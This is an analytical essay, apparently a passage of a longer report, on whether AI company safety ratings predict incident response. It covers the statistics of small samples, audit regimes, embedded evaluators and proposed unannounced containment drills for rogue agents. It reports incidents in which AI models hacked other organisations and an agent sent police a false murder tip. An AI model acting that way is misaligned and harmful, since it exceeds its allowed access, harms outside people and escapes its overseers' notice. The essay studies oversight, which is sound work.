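The differences between pandemics and AI that favour the ratings mostly concern what a company is able to do, such as test a model thoroughly and switch it off. Competition, easily changed promises and harm to outsiders affect what it chooses to do. Ratings should therefore predict whether a company can stop a dangerous model better than they predict whether it will. The events of 2026 do not fully fit this argument, because highly rated companies chose to slow down but failed to notice what their own models were doing. There were too few of these events to refute the argument, which still needs a proper test.

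### What nine companies can show

If someone repeated the pandemic comparison with the nine companies in the July 2026 index, only a very strong link would be statistically significant. The smallest significant correlation among n companies is:

smallest significant correlation = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

Here t is a threshold from standard statistical tables. At the 5 per cent level it is 2.365 for nine companies and 1.973 for 183 countries.

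| What the study compares | Number | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the AI Safety Index | 9 | 0.67 |
| Companies with SaferAI scores | 12 | 0.58 |
| Countries in the study by Jang and colleagues | 59 | 0.26 |
| Countries in the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | 0.15 |

Ledesma and colleagues found an age-adjusted correlation of −0.39 for the GHS Index. With 183 countries, that result was very unlikely to be due to chance. If a link of that strength existed among AI companies, a study of nine would detect it only about one time in six. With nine companies, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true link could be very strong, absent or slightly in the opposite direction.

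Measurement error makes this worse. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not error, so a perfect measure has a reliability of 1. If the errors in the rating and in the measure of conduct are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of conduct measure)

Suppose the true correlation between safety and conduct is 0.6, which would make ratings very useful. Suppose also that the rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of conduct only 0.5, because it depends on one or two incidents per company and on incomplete accounts of them. The observed correlation would then be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. A researcher would need about 52 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even with perfect measures, a study of nine companies would detect the true correlation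 only about 40 per cent of the time.

The reliabilities in this example are assumptions. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual reliability of its index. Errors in the rating and in the measure of conduct may also be related, which could make the observed correlation too high. For example, a company that falsely says it can contain an incident quickly, and later falsely says that it did, gets credit in both.

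A null result among nine companies would therefore be weak evidence about whether ratings work. A very clear pattern could still be informative. If ratings and speed were unrelated, there would be only a one in 84 chance that the three highest-rated companies also had the three fastest responses. But the three highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have far more money and staff than most of the others, and either could explain a faster response. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of safety practices and size.

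### What auditors see, who pays them and who reads the results

An auditor with enough access could check claims that raters have to take on trust. A voluntary American agreement, a California law and a European code all encourage outside scrutiny of AI companies.

| | What outsiders examine | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether controls work, with no defined level of access | The company hires the auditor | A committee of the company's board |
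| California's SB 53 | The company's published framework | The law's duty to publish involves no auditor | Anyone can read the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly models, through independent evaluation | Usually the company or charitable donors | The EU's AI Office gets the framework, and contracts often restrict what evaluators publish |

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company sets controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though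 President Trump called it morally binding.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed to announce a timetable for their technical controls, but none of the published deadlines is for releasing an audit.

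An auditor could judge whether a company's controls work in practice from documents alone. One auditor might read the company's own test reports, while another might spend a week trying to make the controls fail. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that an audit firm could agree to a narrow scope, or audit controls it had helped design, and still issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real.

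SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. That coverage matters because the Hugging Face break-in came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its later conduct, but only if they learn about that conduct from another source. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may" pause, a regulator would struggle to prove that the company broke it by not pausing.

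The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring independent outside evaluations, including after a model's release. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories need these evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues report that few exist. They estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed, so the code did not cover many of the companies that outsiders know least about.

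Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best current practice and the top two not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote audits, so they have an interest in the field growing, but they are frank about its weaknesses. An audit would probably have to reach at least the second level to be of much use in predicting how a company would act in an emergency.

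The way auditors are paid gives them a reason to be lenient. AI companies and charitable donors currently fund most of this work, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients encouraged auditors to approve what they saw. Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay using a levy on the industry. The researchers don't yet recommend either alternative because there is little evidence on how well they work.

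Audits also go out of date. The bank ratings studied by Cole and Gunther became much less useful after about half a year, but Brundage and colleagues think an audit of an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Evaluation methods may go out of date too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them.

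Stationing evaluators inside the company could solve part of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include reporting incidents and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties.

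Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of bank supervisors, and could observe companies' practices in a way that no existing raters do. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can make it correct its accounts. Without similar job security and authority, the evaluators' main protection would be a firm right to publish what they find.

Choosing evaluators whom everyone trusts will be difficult. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Another option is a common industry body that tests models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September. Such a body could apply the same tests to every member,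 but it would need protection from the members because it would be judging them.

### What the companies rehearse

Exercises can show how people make decisions, which most audits can't. But the best-known report of AI companies rehearsing a disaster describes them preparing for the public reaction. On 9 October 2026, Curi reported in Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. The planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

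This is sensible planning for a company that expects angry politicians, but it doesn't show whether staff could find and stop a rogue model. Kahn also notes that Axios cited no specific sources. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI told Axios that it runs preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" scenarios. Some of these may cover containment, but the description sounds more like a discussion than a live drill. Someone in a discussion can say that the company would shut the model down within an hour, but a drill would show whether the person on duty had the necessary permissions, knew whom to call and was willing to interrupt an expensive training run at three in the morning.

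In June 2024, an American government cyber defence group also held a four-hour exercise with OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It tested how the government and companies share information about threats. The organisers did not publish the scenario, so outsiders can't use the exercise to compare the participants. Britain's Exercise Cygnus at least produced a list of lessons that an inquiry could later check.

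### A test that could settle the question

In a better test, raters would publish their scores and say which companies they expected to do best, then compare those predictions with how fast the companies responded to the same surprise. The test should also include a simple forecast based on each company's revenue or number of staff, because in some studies national income predicted pandemic results about as well as the GHS Index did. A safety rating adds little if it predicts no better than company size.

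Everyone would also have to agree on when each clock starts and stops. These definitions would suit an incident in which an AI agent leaves the systems it is allowed to use:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent first breaks its limits | Staff confirm that something is wrong |
| Decision | Staff confirm it | A person with authority orders a stop |
| Containment | The order goes out | The agent is no longer active anywhere |
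| Notification | Staff confirm it | Affected organisations and authorities know |
| Disclosure | Staff confirm it | The company publishes an account |

Timing detection, decision and shutdown separately helps show the cause of a delay, which a single total can hide. Suppose two companies each take 20 hours to stop an agent. The first takes 18 hours to notice the problem, one to decide and one to shut the agent down, so it needs better monitoring. The second notices within an hour but spends 18 arguing about whether to interrupt a training run, then stops the agent in an hour. It needs someone with clear authority to decide.

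Real incidents could supply some of these times. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models first broke into another organisation during testing in April 2026, and that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew until about the end of July, so detection took at least three months. In October, Anthropic revealed that an agent had filled in parts of American visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. The governments involved learned of this months later, but Kahn writes that Anthropic seems to have found the incidents only recently, while going back through its records. If so, detection also took up most of that delay.

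The White House responded by ordering the leading AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the administration's AI task force has told companies to report incidents. The order should make disclosure faster, but because it covers only known incidents, it gives companies little reason to look harder for others.

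Unannounced drills avoid that problem because the organisers know when the incident began. An independent team could install a harmless program on a company's systems to imitate a rogue agent, for example by copying dummy files to an outside server. Two or three people at the company would know about the drill so they could step in if it caused real trouble. The team would draw the date and scenario at random from a sealed list. All companies would face scenarios of similar difficulty, and none would help choose them. European regulators left a government default out of their 2011 bank stress test, and companies would be similarly tempted to leave out the accident they feared most.

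The organisers would publish every company's times, including failures, and list any company that refused to take part, but they could withhold technical details that would help an attacker. Publishing only the good results would make secretive companies look safest, as incident counts do.

Several drills per company would make the measure of conduct more reliable. If one drill has a reliability of 0.5, the average of k drills has:

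reliability of the average = 0.5k ÷ (1 + 0.5 × (k − 1))

Four drills would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. In the earlier example, the observed correlation would rise from 0.38 to 0.48, still below the 0.67 needed for statistical significance with nine companies. One year of drills could therefore reveal only an extremely strong link. But testing nine companies each year for five years would give 36 year-to-year changes. Researchers could check whether a company responded faster after its rating rose, which would remove the effect of lasting differences such as the country it is based in. These changes would not be fully independent, because one event can affect all the companies, but they would be more informative than a single ranking.

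Drills would test some decisions better than others. Stopping a program planted for a drill costs a company little, whereas a company that delays a major launch could lose billions of dollars and its lead over a rival. Researchers would have to study companies' willingness to delay a launch through real cases, by recording what each company had promised, when it learned that a model had crossed a danger threshold and what it did next. Companies would also train for the drills, which would be welcome if it made them faster in real emergencies. The scenarios would have to keep changing so that companies could not just rehearse the ones they knew.

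The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could adopt such drills. They include five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, counting xAI as part of SpaceX. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all have low ratings, and without them the drills could not be used to test whether low-rated companies respond worse. With only five companies, a correlation between ratings and drill results would also have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.
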